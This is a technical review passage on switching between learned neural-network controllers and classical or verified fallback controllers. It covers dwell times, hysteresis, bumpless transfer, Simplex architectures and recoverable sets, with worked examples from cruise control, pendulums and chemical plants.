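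*BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) provides a good test of how selectors perform on unfamiliar inputs. Its hybrid switches a humanoid robot between two learned controllers. One controls the arms and legs separately and moves the arms more precisely, while the other controls the whole body together and is better at running. The selector chooses a controller five times a second, and the controllers send 50 commands a second. A simulated trial succeeds if the robot completes a sequence of motions without falling.

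The team built one selector that observes the robot's state and the planned motion, and another that observes only the planned motion. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Selector | Training sequences | Known motions, new sequences | New motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot state and motion | 80.8 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
| Motion only | 77.8 | 65.7 | 70.6 |
| Both, with a familiarity rule | 85.2 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
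| Robot state and motion, trained by reward alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two controllers alone | 52.2 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

The selector with more information did better on familiar motions, but its success rate fell by half on new ones, where it also switched more than twice as often. Most of this loss came from choosing the wrong controller, since the motion-only selector completed 70.6 percent of the new sequences with the same two controllers. Both controllers also did worse on the new motions when used alone.

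On the real robot, Baek and colleagues observed that poor tracking by the active controller could shift the selector's inputs and destabilise the switching.

### Restrictions, penalties and overrides

One reply to the objection is to limit the selector to choices that cannot do much harm. In *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026) admit only controllers that each stabilise the plant. Their selector uses a known model to calculate how well every candidate would have performed so far under the same disturbances, and favours the better ones. A fixed filter then keeps each chosen controller in place for at least τ steps.

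Suppose any candidate can enlarge the error by a factor of at most κ at first, and then shrinks this bound by a factor ρ per step. If

κ · ρ^τ < 1

the error stays bounded whatever the selector proposes. In the team's example κ is 5.2 and ρ is 0.78, so seven steps are enough. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the learning, which answers the objection as far as stability is concerned.

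Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated plant with two state variables and four linear controllers, two of which destabilise the plant if they alternate. With costs designed to provoke frequent switching, removing the filter led to much larger errors and higher costs. But for a plant that starts at its target, with disturbances of at most 0.2 per step, the formula guarantees only that the error stays below about 290. The method also requires a known model and a proof that each candidate controller is stabilising. Neural network policies usually lack such a proof.

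*Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) relaxes these requirements. Its algorithm works on an unknown plant and allows candidate controllers that destabilise it, but keeps each of these active long enough to recognise that it is destabilising. The algorithm still guarantees a limit on how strongly disturbances are amplified.

Heavy penalties for violations are a weaker remedy. SIEGE's coordinators were trained with such a penalty and did well, but the published comparison includes no coordinator trained without it, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. The state-aware selector in *BAT* was trained with a penalty for falls, but its success rate still halved on new motions. When it was trained on reward alone, without examples of good switching times, it never completed a sequence.

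A penalty also discourages violations without forbidding them. If the penalty is 1,000 points and choosing one controller leads to a violation once in 100,000 decisions, the average penalty is 0.01 points per decision. A selector that maximises reward will still choose that controller if doing so otherwise gains 0.02 points per decision. And the selector can learn from penalties only for violations that occur during training.

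The third reply is to let a fixed rule override the selector. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that other components can check a high-level proposal before the robot acts on it, whereas a network that directly commands motor torques leaves little room for correction. A selector's proposal is especially simple because it is just the name of one controller. A rule could also cap the learned blending weights that Ramakrishna and colleagues used, though this would take more effort.

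*BAT* includes an override of this kind. A formula scores how common the recent sequence of movements was in the training data. When the two selectors disagree, the hybrid follows the state-aware one if the sequence is familiar and the motion-only one if it is not. This raised success on new motions from 41.3 to 71.3 percent, but the motion-only selector alone achieved 70.6 percent, a difference of one sequence in 160. Almost all of the benefit on new motions therefore came from ignoring the state-aware selector. The rule was more useful on training sequences, where the hybrid beat both selectors. The motion-only selector is also a neural network, so the override reduces the risk from unfamiliar inputs but still relies on an unverified component.

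Multi-CALF's schedule is also an override, but it depends on time rather than on how dangerous the plant's state is. It restricts the base policy least at the start of a run, even if the plant starts close to a limit.

None of these learned selectors was combined with a rule that checks the plant's state against a hard limit. For cruise control, such a rule could override the selector and use a designated controller whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below the safe distance plus 5 metres. The designer would still have to know which controller is safer there, and the learned one was safer in the benchmark's falsification trials.

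## What happens when control changes hands

Switching can cause problems even when the selector chooses the right controller. The two controllers may be about to send very different commands, and one may have been idle for minutes. Switching too often can also undo what both controllers have achieved.

### Noise at a single threshold

Suppose a cruise-control rule chooses the controller based on the margin, which is the gap minus the safe distance. The learned controller drives while the margin is at least 5 metres, and the classical controller takes over below that. The radar can be wrong by up to half a metre either way, with every error in that range equally likely. If the true margin stays at exactly 5 metres, half of the measurements fall on each side of the threshold. With ten measurements a second, control changes hands about five times a second. At a true margin of 5.3 metres, it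 still changes hands about three times a second.

The fixed rule then becomes random switching with a hold time of 0.1 seconds. If the controllers' commands differ by 2 m/s², the command to the throttle and brake jumps by that amount every 0.2 seconds. Xu and Tran, who switched between two policies on a real cart and pendulum, warn that such chattering can wear out the actuator and destabilise the system.

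Chattering can also happen without noise. If the margin shrinks at 1 m/s under the learned controller and grows at 1 m/s under the classical one, each controller pushes the car back across the threshold, and control switches between them at almost every step.

Even a single network can have such a boundary. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, trained a policy to steer a simulated vehicle past an obstacle. The policy passes on the left if the vehicle is left of the centre line, and on the right otherwise. With noise of magnitude 0.1 in the measured position, a vehicle that started 0.15 to either side got past, but one that started in the middle hit the obstacle. The noise made the policy alternate between steering left and right, so the vehicle followed a nearly straight path, much as it would have if the two commands had been averaged.

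### Two thresholds and the delay they cost

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for leaving the learned controller and returning to it. In the example, the classical controller could take over when the margin falls below 5 metres and hand back only when it exceeds 6.5 metres. With errors of up to half a metre either way, noise alone can trigger both changes only if the thresholds are less than 1 metre apart, and here they are 1.5 metres apart. Without noise, the car now takes 1.5 seconds to move between the thresholds, so control changes hands every 1.5 seconds instead of at almost every step.

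Separating the two thresholds delays one of the switches, and the designer can choose which one. If the margin grows at 0.5 m/s after an upset, raising the return threshold by 1.5 metres keeps the classical controller in charge for three more seconds, which sacrifices some performance. If the designer instead kept the return threshold at 5 metres and lowered the takeover threshold to 3.5, then with the gap closing at 3 m/s, the classical controller would take over half a second later, when the car is already closer to the limit. It is therefore better to add the extra distance to the return threshold.

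De Priester and colleagues applied hysteresis to their vehicle by training two policies, one for passing on each side, whose regions overlap around the centre line. The active policy keeps control until the vehicle leaves that policy's region. With the same noise, the vehicle passed the obstacle from all five starting positions, whichever policy was active first. They say the overlap should be wider than the magnitude of the noise. If that magnitude is the largest error in either direction, the cruise-control calculation suggests that an overlap of twice that magnitude would be safer.

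Xu and Tran found the right switching conditions by tuning. Their first rule let the balancing policy take over only in states where their analysis showed it would succeed, but this was too restrictive. They then widened the region and made the conditions for leaving it different from those for entering. This lengthened the time between switches without imposing a fixed minimum. A region that is hard to enter can keep the balancing policy from taking over. In one run, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without reaching the region.

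### Stored error and the waiting time

Hysteresis slows switching, but it doesn't determine how slow the switching must be. Control theorists work this out with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the plant a number V that measures its error. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls throughout every run under its corresponding controller. For a pendulum with friction, energy nearly meets these conditions. The angle alone isn't enough, because a pendulum swinging through its lowest point has no error in its angle but is still moving.

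Each controller generally has its own function. Suppose that under controller A, V_A falls at a rate of at least λ, so that after T seconds it is at most e^(−λT) times its starting value. When B takes over, the state of the plant is the same, but V_B now measures the stored error, and V_B may be larger than V_A. Let μ be the largest possible ratio between the two, in either direction. (This μ is unrelated to the fuel system's deviation.) One hold of length T followed by a switch then multiplies the measure by at most

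μ · e^(−λT)

This factor is below 1, so the stored error shrinks from switch to switch, whenever

T > ln(μ) / λ

The minimum time between switches is called the dwell time. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, it must exceed 1.386 / 0.5, or about 2.8 seconds.

| Time between switches | Largest factor per switch | Largest factor after ten switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.43 | about 7,100 |
| 2 s | 1.47 | 48 |
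| 2.8 s | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 4 s | 0.54 | 0.002 |

The factors are upper limits, so a hybrid that switches every two seconds may still be stable, but this argument does not guarantee it.

The matrices A1 and A2 show where the factor μ comes from. A2 sets x to zero and replaces y with 3x, so a suitable measure of the error for A2 gives x much more weight than y, for example V = 90x² + y². One step under A2 reduces this measure to 9x², which is at most a tenth of its previous value. The corresponding measure for A1 is x² + 90y², so a switch can multiply the measure by up to 90. If each controller runs for two steps, the factor per hold is at most 90 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.9, and the error shrinks. If the controllers switch at every step, the factor is at most 90 · 0.1 = 9, which matches the growth of the squared error when the two alternated.

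### Slow on average

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that linear plants stay stable if switching is slow enough on average, even if up to N₀ switches come in quick succession. Their λ is the decay rate of the error itself. V is squared and decays twice as fast, so their formulas contain 2λ.

A burst of switches can temporarily increase the error enough to break a hard limit, even if the plant is stable in the long run. With the numbers above, an average of four seconds between switches and N₀ = 3, the upper bound on the stored error first rises by a factor of 4³ = 64. It then falls by about 15 percent per second and takes 27 seconds to return to its starting value.

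The simple formula ln(μ)/λ can require a longer dwell time than necessary. In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) explain that other methods can establish shorter dwell times, but only if the designer can calculate how the plant moves under each controller. They also give an example of a dwell time that ensures stability as a strict minimum between switches but is too short as an average. The formula is safe for both uses.

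Hysteresis can enforce an average dwell time in designs that choose controllers by a score. In Hespanha and Morse's design, each candidate's score reflects recent prediction errors, and control changes only if another candidate's score is better by a factor of 1 + h. If there are m candidates and old errors fade from the scores at a rate f, the average time between switches is at least

ln(1 + h) / (f · m)

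apart from a limited number of extra switches. With two candidates, f = 0.1 per second and h = 1, so that the new score must be half as large as the old one, this gives about 3.5 seconds. The result holds with noise and disturbances, but it assumes that one of the candidates' models fits the plant.

A fixed waiting time is riskier than hysteresis if the active controller performs badly, because that controller stays in charge until the wait ends. With a 2.8-second wait, a car at 30 m/s travels 84 metres before the classical controller can take over from the learned one. Hespanha and Morse warn that the state of a nonlinear plant can grow without bound before a forced wait ends. However, the waiting time can differ between the two directions. The classical controller may take over at once if it then keeps control for 2 · ln(μ)/λ, or about 5.5 seconds in the example, which covers both switches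 in the cycle. The guarantee still requires the stored error to fall under both controllers.

### Why a neural network rarely comes with λ and μ

For linear controllers on a linear plant, a computer can find both numbers. *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) gives the formula for μ when each controller has a quadratic measure, V = xᵀPx, with its own matrix P. The smallest valid μ for a switch from controller i to controller j is the largest eigenvalue of P_j · P_i⁻¹.

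Training a neural network by reinforcement learning does not produce a matrix P. The designer would have to find a measure that decreases in every state the plant can reach, but simulations cover only the states they visit. Tatari's learned steering controller converged in 122 of 125 runs. In the other three the car left the path, so no positive λ exists for those starting positions.

The argument also requires both controllers to settle at the same target. Tatari's network settled about 4 millimetres from the target, so the measure stops falling near it. In the cruise-control example, if one controller settles at a margin below 5 metres and the other above 6.5, the hybrid will cycle between them forever, and a longer wait only makes the cycles slower.

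Estimates from simulation are still useful as a first guess. An error in λ matters more than one in μ. If λ is really 0.25 instead of 0.5, the required wait doubles to 5.5 seconds, while doubling μ from 4 to 8 raises it only to 4.2 seconds.

When a learned policy's behavior cannot be proved, one option is to assume it. In *Planning for Change* (2026), a learned policy moves a robot arm until it touches an object, and a controller that adapts through small test movements then takes over permanently. The stability guarantee depends on the assumption that the learned policy moves the arm straight toward the object, up to a bounded error. Because control switches only once, alternating between controllers cannot cause instability.

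Another approach is to keep the network from acting near the target. The hybrid in *Extended Radial Basis Function Controller for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) behaves like a linear controller near its operating point and has that controller's stability properties there. Linear theory does not show that the plant will reach this region. In tests with changed plant parameters, the hybrid did about as well as the linear controller.

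### An idle controller that keeps integrating

Even a single, well-timed switch can go wrong if the incoming controller has memory. In a PID controller, the memory is the integral term. Suppose the learned controller holds the car at a steady 0.5 m/s below its target speed for 40 seconds. An idle PI controller with gains k_P = 0.4 and k_I = 0.1 keeps integrating this error, although its command goes nowhere. The integral reaches 0.5 · 40 = 20 metres, so the controller's first command on taking over is

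u = 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 20 = 2.2 m/s²

On a flat road, the learned controller's last command was close to zero, so the car goes from steady driving to its maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² to correct a speed error of 0.5 m/s. It then overshoots its target speed, because the integral shrinks only while the car is driving too fast. The excess speed, added up over time, must reach 20 metres, for example 2 m/s for ten seconds.

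This build-up is called windup. It also happens in a PID controller that works alone, whenever the command exceeds what the actuator can deliver.

Bumpless transfer avoids the jump by setting the integral at the moment of takeover so that the first new command equals the last old one:

integral = (u_last − k_P · e) / k_I

In the example, this is (0 − 0.2) / 0.1 = −2 metres. The first command is then zero, and the command initially rises by 0.05 m/s² per second as the controller corrects the error.

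An anti-windup scheme can keep the idle controller ready all the time. One common scheme, back-calculation, compares the command that the PI controller computed with the command that the actuator received. If I is the integral term's contribution to the command,

rate of change of I = k_I · e + (u_sent − u_PI) / T

where T sets how quickly the difference disappears. With T = 1 second, the idle controller's command settles just 0.05 m/s² above the learned controller's. The same formula also handles an actuator at its limit, provided that u_sent is the command after all switching, blending and limiting. Simply resetting the integral to zero is easier and would give a first command of 0.2 m/s² here, but on a hill it would discard the extra throttle that the car needs.

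Matching the last command is a mistake if that command was the reason for the takeover. Suppose the car is 3 m/s too fast and the learned controller commands full acceleration, 2 m/s². After a bumpless transfer, the PI controller starts from that command and keeps accelerating the car for about two and a half seconds, even without actuator lag. If its integral were reset to zero instead, it would immediately brake at 1.2 m/s². A hybrid may therefore need a smooth handover for ordinary switches and an abrupt one for emergencies.

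Learned controllers can have memory too. The DDPG network in MathWorks' cruise-control example receives the integral of the speed error, and the improved version of the tokamak controller receives the integral of the error in the plasma's height. If the integral keeps growing while the network is idle, the network may take over with an input far outside its training range. The learned controller in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The paper attributes its combination of accurate speed tracking and fairly smooth commands to this memory. But no simple formula gives the internal state that would make the network's first command match the previous controller's last one. A designer could keep the network running on live measurements while another controller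 drives, and should include such periods in its training.

### From 65 to 120 beats per minute

A jump between commands can do harm even if both are reasonable. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues applied a Simplex design to a heart pacemaker in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009). According to Ramakrishna and colleagues, a sudden change from one controller's 65 beats per minute to the other's 120 can make a patient dizzy. In a car, passengers feel a sudden change of acceleration as a jerk.

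One remedy is to change the blending weight gradually. Ramakrishna and colleagues used steps of 0.05 on their model car. With steps of that size, a change from 65 to 120 beats per minute would take 20 steps of 2.75 beats per minute each. At one step per second, the heart would have 20 seconds to adjust.

During a gradual change, though, the hybrid averages the two controllers' outputs and has all the weaknesses of an averaging controller. Averaging is harmless when every value in between is safe, as with rates between 65 and 120, but a path between two routes around an obstacle can lead into the obstacle. The outgoing controller also keeps most of the influence at first. If the weight shifts evenly over two seconds, a failing learned controller has more than half of it for the first second.

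Some designs prevent the command from jumping when control switches. *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024) chooses the controllers' gains so that the command stays smooth across switches, since abrupt changes can damage circuit components. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) combines a safety mode with a performance mode that can run any controller, including a learned one. Under certain conditions, the command is continuous across transitions between the modes, which can also prevent chattering. Both methods require a model of the plant.

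### Limits belong after the combination

Engineers commonly restrict both the size of a command and how fast it may change. In a hybrid, applying these limits to each constituent is not enough. If w is the blending weight and Δ stands for the change from one step to the next, the final command changes by

Δu = w · Δu_learned + (1 − w) · Δu_classical + Δw · (u_learned − u_classical)

where w is the new weight and the last bracket contains the old commands. Limits on the constituents restrict only the first two terms. The last one depends on how far the controllers disagree, and in a full switch Δw is 1 or −1, so the whole disagreement reaches the actuator at once. If the learned controller holds a constant 1.5 m/s² and the classical one a constant −2, neither command is changing at all. A switch between them still produces a jump of 3.5 m/s² in a tenth of a second.

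Similarly, a weighted average of two commands within a size limit always stays within that limit, but their sum may not. If a steering command of 0.4 radians is already at the limit, adding a residual correction of 0.1 radians exceeds it.

The magnitude and rate limits should therefore act on the combined command, just before the actuator. Each constituent controller that has an integral term or another record of past commands should then receive the limited command, so that its stored state reflects what the plant received. MPC also needs the limited command if it constrains the change from the previous command, because otherwise it measures that change from a command the plant never received.

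A rate limit also delays emergency braking. If the acceleration command may change by at most 5 m/s² per second, going from full acceleration at 2 m/s² to full braking at −3 m/s² takes at least one second. A designer can allow faster changes toward braking than away from it. Neither kind of limit blocks a command that is wrong but within the permitted range.

### Missing limits in 62 Simulink models

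In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) examined whether such limits appear in practice. They collected 62 public models, half with traditional controllers and half with AI-enabled ones, and sorted each controller's blocks into categories. One category contains the blocks engineers use to enforce constraints, such as rate limiters and saturation blocks, which cap a signal's size. It also includes related blocks such as dead zones and relays.

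| Type of controller | Models | With at least one such block |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 11 | 8 |
| MPC | 6 | 0 |
| Other traditional | 14 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23 | 0 |
| Other neural networks | 3 | 2 |
| Fuzzy logic | 5 | 2 |

Overall, 32 percent of the traditional controllers had such a block, compared with 13 percent of the AI-enabled ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that constraints have largely moved from the visible structure into training, where rewards and penalties discourage unwanted commands. An engineer who inspects the finished model cannot see the constraints imposed in training.

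The contrast between traditional and AI-enabled controllers is less general than it looks from the totals. Most of it comes from the difference between PID and reinforcement learning, and the other AI-enabled controllers had these blocks more often than the traditional group as a whole. The 23 reinforcement-learning models also share a standard wrapper, so they are closer to one design decision than to 23 independent ones. A controller without these blocks may still have limits. MPC can handle them inside its optimisation, a network's output layer can cap its command, and an actuator's limits may be in the plant model, where the study did not count blocks.

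People who review such models may nevertheless expect more protection than there is. In a survey, 13 practitioners rated how essential constraint blocks were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 for AI-enabled controllers and 2.5 for traditional ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul suspect that the participants mistook blocks that only transform a signal for blocks that limit it.

Their example of an electric motor shows how a hybrid could have the same problem. In the traditional version, saturation blocks inside the current controller limit the motor's current. In the AI-enabled version, a learned policy replaces that controller, and the rest of the model stays the same. If an engineer built a hybrid by placing the policy beside the old controller and adding a switch after both, the saturation blocks would limit the current only while the old controller was active.

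## Switching to a verified fallback controller

The benchmark's switching rules are meant to pick the controller that will perform better in the current state. A Simplex architecture instead lets an unverified controller run for as long as a simple, verified one could still take over and keep the plant safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) credits the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025), the architecture was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

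The architecture has three parts. The high-performance controller, today often a neural network, controls the plant in normal operation. The fallback controller is simple enough to analyse and may do no more than stop the plant. The decision module monitors the plant and selects which of the two controls it.

### Why the learned controller needs no proof

The recoverable set contains all states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe. The method assumes that the plant starts in this set. At every decision, the module predicts where the learned controller's command would take the plant by the next decision. If the predicted state is in the set, the module sends the command to the plant. If not, the fallback takes over, and it can keep the plant safe because the current state is in the set.

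The safety argument does not depend on how the learned controller computes its command, so a network that produced random commands would be just as safe, although useless. The designer has to prove only that the fallback works from every state in the set, and that the module's prediction and membership check are correct. The set that the module uses may leave out states from the true set, which reduces performance, but it must not include any states outside it.

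A classical controller is not automatically a valid fallback. The benchmark's reactor MPC violated its limit in almost every falsification trial, and nobody has identified the states from which it would stay within that limit. To turn the benchmark's hybrids into Simplex designs, an engineer would first need either a recoverable set for the classical controller or a different fallback.

### A car that needs 42 metres

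Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the decision module checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. Braking from speed v at a rate b takes v²/(2b) metres, here 40. The car also travels 2 metres between two checks, so control must pass to the fallback while the obstacle is at least

d = v · 0.1 + v² / (2b) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres

away. With a fixed threshold of 30 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 10 to 11 m/s, depending on when the last check took place.

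| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) | Result with a 30 m threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | takes over 19 m earlier than necessary |
| 15 | 24 | takes over 6 m earlier than necessary |
| 20 | 42 | hits the obstacle at 10 to 11 m/s |
| 30 | 93 | hits the obstacle at about 25 m/s |

A designer who tunes a fixed threshold for average performance could easily choose 30 metres. On most approaches the learned controller brakes in time by itself, so a larger threshold only adds needless interventions. If the controller fails to brake on one approach in 1,000, a test of 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of containing no such failure, in which case the 30-metre threshold looks better than a larger one in every respect.

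For the robot arm that changed controller near its joint limits, a range of thresholds worked almost equally well because average path length was the only measure of performance. With a threshold for recoverability, even a small error on the unsafe side can cause a failure. At 20 m/s, a threshold of 41 metres can already lead to a collision at 3 m/s.

The 42-metre figure also holds only if the car keeps its speed until the fallback takes over and then brakes fully at once. If the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the last interval, the car needs 42.8 metres. With the actuator lag of the cruise-control model, it needs about 51 metres. Unlike with the benchmark's hand-made rules, an engineer can retrain the network without recalculating the threshold, because none of these figures depends on the network's training.

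*A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) uses a design of this kind for a left turn across oncoming traffic. A network sets the throttle, and a PID emergency brake overrides it when a collision threatens. The brake is also active during training, and the reward penalises each activation, so the network learns to drive in a way that rarely triggers it. Aksjonov and Kyrki want the brake to act only when a collision is "inevitable". This rule is sound if the word means inevitable unless the car brakes, but a brake that waited until a collision was literally inevitable would act too late to prevent it.

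### A recoverable set for a pendulum

Most plants have no formula as simple as the one for stopping distance. Nesti and colleagues use two test systems, the first of which is a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller must keep the pole upright. The pendulum's state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities, and the fallback is a linear controller designed from a linearised model.

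The team approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid around the upright position, which contains every state with

xᵀPx < 1

The matrix P comes from an optimisation that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible while including only states that are recoverable according to the model. The decision module only has to compute one number. The fallback takes over when this number reaches 1, and the network regains control when it falls below 0.1. Because the number is quadratic in the state, the deviation must shrink to about a third of its size at the ellipsoid's edge before the network regains control.

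The team checked the ellipsoid by sampling states on its boundary and varying the model's parameters by 5 percent. They found no state from which the fallback failed. When someone pushed the real pendulum, the network drove it toward instability, the fallback stabilized it, and the network then resumed control.

The safety argument relies on checking the predicted state, but the module checks the current one, so a very bad command could in principle push the pendulum out of the recoverable set between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left the prediction out to save computing time. The problem never occurred in their experiments because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set.

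The network can also respond too late, because it runs under Linux, which does not guarantee response times. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds. The decision module therefore checks whether a fresh command has arrived and can use the fallback if the network is late. The fallback and the decision module run under a separate real-time operating system, so a crash or an intrusion on the Linux side does not stop them.

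### Limiting an uncertified linear controller

The pendulum's designers had a good model. Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, consider an operator who does not know the plant's equations. The plant is linear and random noise disturbs it at every step:

x_next = A · x + B · u + noise

The operator can measure the whole state x and has two linear controllers. The learned one, u = K₁x, comes from noisy data and may destabilise the plant. The fallback, u = K₀x, performs worse but is known to stabilise it. The hybrid uses K₁ until the size of the state reaches a threshold M, then uses K₀ for t steps and checks the size again.

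Lu and Mo measure performance by the long-run average of a quadratic cost, which penalises deviations and large commands. With a destabilising K₁ alone, this cost is infinite. They prove that the switching rule keeps it finite for any K₁, M and t, but their upper bound on the cost depends on K₁, because a sufficiently bad controller can push the plant far beyond M in a single step.

Their follow-up, *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (Lu and Mo, 2022), removes this dependence. Its hybrid switches to the fallback when the two controllers' commands differ by M or more. While K₁ is in use, its command therefore differs from the fallback's by less than M, so the plant behaves as if the stabilising fallback were always in use and a bounded disturbance were acting on the plant.

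The single-error plant from the discussion of random switching shows the difference. Let the next error be x + u. The fallback u = −0.5x halves the error at every step. Suppose the learned controller multiplies it by 1.3, or by 5 if training went very badly. There is no noise, and the initial error is small.

| Learned controller multiplies the error by | Largest error if the hybrid falls back at \|x\| ≥ 10 | Largest error if it falls back at a command difference ≥ 8 |
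|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 50 | 8.9 |
| any factor | no common limit | 16 |

The 16 in the last row follows from the fallback controller alone. Each step halves the previous error and adds at most 8, so an error that starts below 16 stays below 16.

With noise, neither rule guarantees that the state stays within a given range, because Gaussian noise can occasionally be arbitrarily large. Lu and Mo prove that the average cost stays finite. This is valuable for a chemical process that can tolerate short deviations, but it would not be enough for the car in front of an obstacle.

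Switching also has a price when the learned controller is good, since a large disturbance can trigger the fallback unnecessarily. Lu and Mo show that for a stabilising K₁, with M and t large enough, the extra cost is at most of the order

t^(1/4) · e^(−c·M²)

where c depends on the plant and the controllers. The exponential term shrinks very quickly. If it is 0.1 for some M, it is 0.0001 for twice that M. For noise with more frequent extreme values, the guarantee is much weaker, and doubling M only halves the bound. Raising M is not free either, because the limit on the cost with a destabilising controller grows with M².

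The waiting time t serves a similar purpose to a dwell time. In a small example with two state variables, the learned controller alone made the state diverge. With t = 1, the state oscillated around the threshold. With t = 30, the hybrid switched to the fallback once, and the plant was stable afterwards.

Both papers also use a simplified linear version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, with eight state variables and four inputs. Lu and Mo altered the optimal controller so that errors grew by about 1 percent per step, or roughly 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. With M = 1 and t = 10, the command-difference rule kept the state from diverging. With the unaltered controller, the unnecessary cost fell toward zero faster than exponentially as they raised M from 0.4 to 3.1.

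In another simulation, the learned controller improved as data came in, while M and t grew with the logarithm of time. The controller was destabilising at first, but switching kept the cost finite. Once the controller was good, switching raised the cost slightly, and this increase disappeared over time. Growing M and t this way is practical because the operator does not need to know c.

The chemical plant is stable by itself, which makes it an easy case in one respect: the fallback in these simulations was to send no command. An operator of an unstable plant with unknown equations would first have to find a stabilising controller, which is a large part of the problem.

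### When to hand control back

Many Simplex designs never return control to the learned controller. This is safe, but a car whose camera is blinded for a few seconds then drives slowly for the rest of the trip. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) treats the return as a separate decision with its own method.

The module must be able to take control from the learned controller quickly, so it compares the controllers over the next step only. A neural network trained on 111,800 simulated drives estimates each controller's speed and likelihood of collision. Each controller's score is its normalised speed minus its collision likelihood, and the controller with the higher score drives.

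The return is not urgent, because the safer controller drives the car in the meantime. The module therefore runs a tree search that simulates 500 possible futures over the next three road sections, with random changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults. Each switch after the first reduces the score in proportion to the number of switches so far. This penalty applies only to the return, so it never discourages an emergency takeover. Fixed rules also forbid a return at intersections and roundabouts and during lane changes.

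The team tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator. The high-performance controller is a network that steers using three cameras, and CARLA's autopilot is the fallback. The table covers four tracks with 30 runs each. A run failed if the car did not complete the track.

| Design | Failed runs of 120, no fault | Failed runs of 120, centre camera blocked | Median time on track 3, no fault (s) |
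|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 32 | 72 | 291 |
| Autopilot alone | 30 | 30 | 607 |
| Simplex without return | 31 | 31 | 565 |
| Simplex, return by one-step comparison | 3 | 33 | 427 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 | 6 | 362 |

Without a fault, planning the return made little difference to safety, since 3 failures and 1 are too close to tell apart, but it reduced the number of returns on every track, for example from 4.7 to 3.0 per run on track 3. With a permanently blocked camera, planning made a large difference to safety. This is probably because the next step can look harmless even then, while a search over several road sections includes the places where the learned controller would crash.

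All 30 of the autopilot's failures occurred on track 2, which it never finished, and the Simplex design without return also failed there every time. The autopilot, used as the "safety controller", was therefore not a verified fallback, and Dynamic Simplex succeeded on track 2 partly because it switched away from the autopilot in time. The results are good evidence for planning the return, but they provide little evidence about designs with a fallback that works.

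The takeover rule does not guarantee recoverability either, because it lets a higher speed offset a higher likelihood of collision. Suppose the learned controller has a speed score of 0.9 and a 40 percent likelihood of collision, and the autopilot has 0.5 and 2 percent. Their combined scores are 0.50 and 0.48, so the learned controller stays in control. Luo and colleagues expect a real application to add a verified takeover condition, but ran their experiments without one.

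### Several fallbacks and a recoverable set that depends on the road

A fallback controller that can recover from only a small set of states has to take over early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using information about the road ahead and by choosing among several fallbacks. The controlled system is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path.

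How far the robot can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. The team divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a recoverable set for each, because a single set for all curvatures would have to be small. For each small cell of starting states, a program calculated an envelope around all possible motions under the fallback. The cell counts as recoverable if the envelope stays within 1 metre of the path and ends in a small region around the path where the fallback is provably stable. This took about 100 minutes per fallback.

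While the robot drives, the module looks up the curvatures ahead and accepts a state only if it belongs to the set for every one of those curvatures. The learned controller keeps control if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the module can switch to another fallback once the robot is in that fallback's set, but only to a faster one, which limits the number of switches. Each decision took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, within a control period of 50 ms.

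The team first simulated the robot with the equations from their proof. In each run, they reversed the uncertified controller's steering for three seconds, while the fallbacks worked normally. The fallbacks were two versions of the same path-following method, which aims at a point further along the path.

| Fallback | Average deviation at takeover (m) | Average recovery time (s) | Largest deviation (m) |
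|---|---|---|---|
| Slow version, 1.0 m/s | 0.406 | 2.82 | 0.982 |
| Fast version, 1.5 m/s | 0.392 | 2.34 | 0.964 |
| Both | 0.439 | 2.46 | 0.967 |

The robot never strayed more than 1 metre from the path in any of the 1,000 runs per row, as the proof requires. Having two fallbacks let the uncertified controller go only about 8 percent further from the path before a fallback took over.

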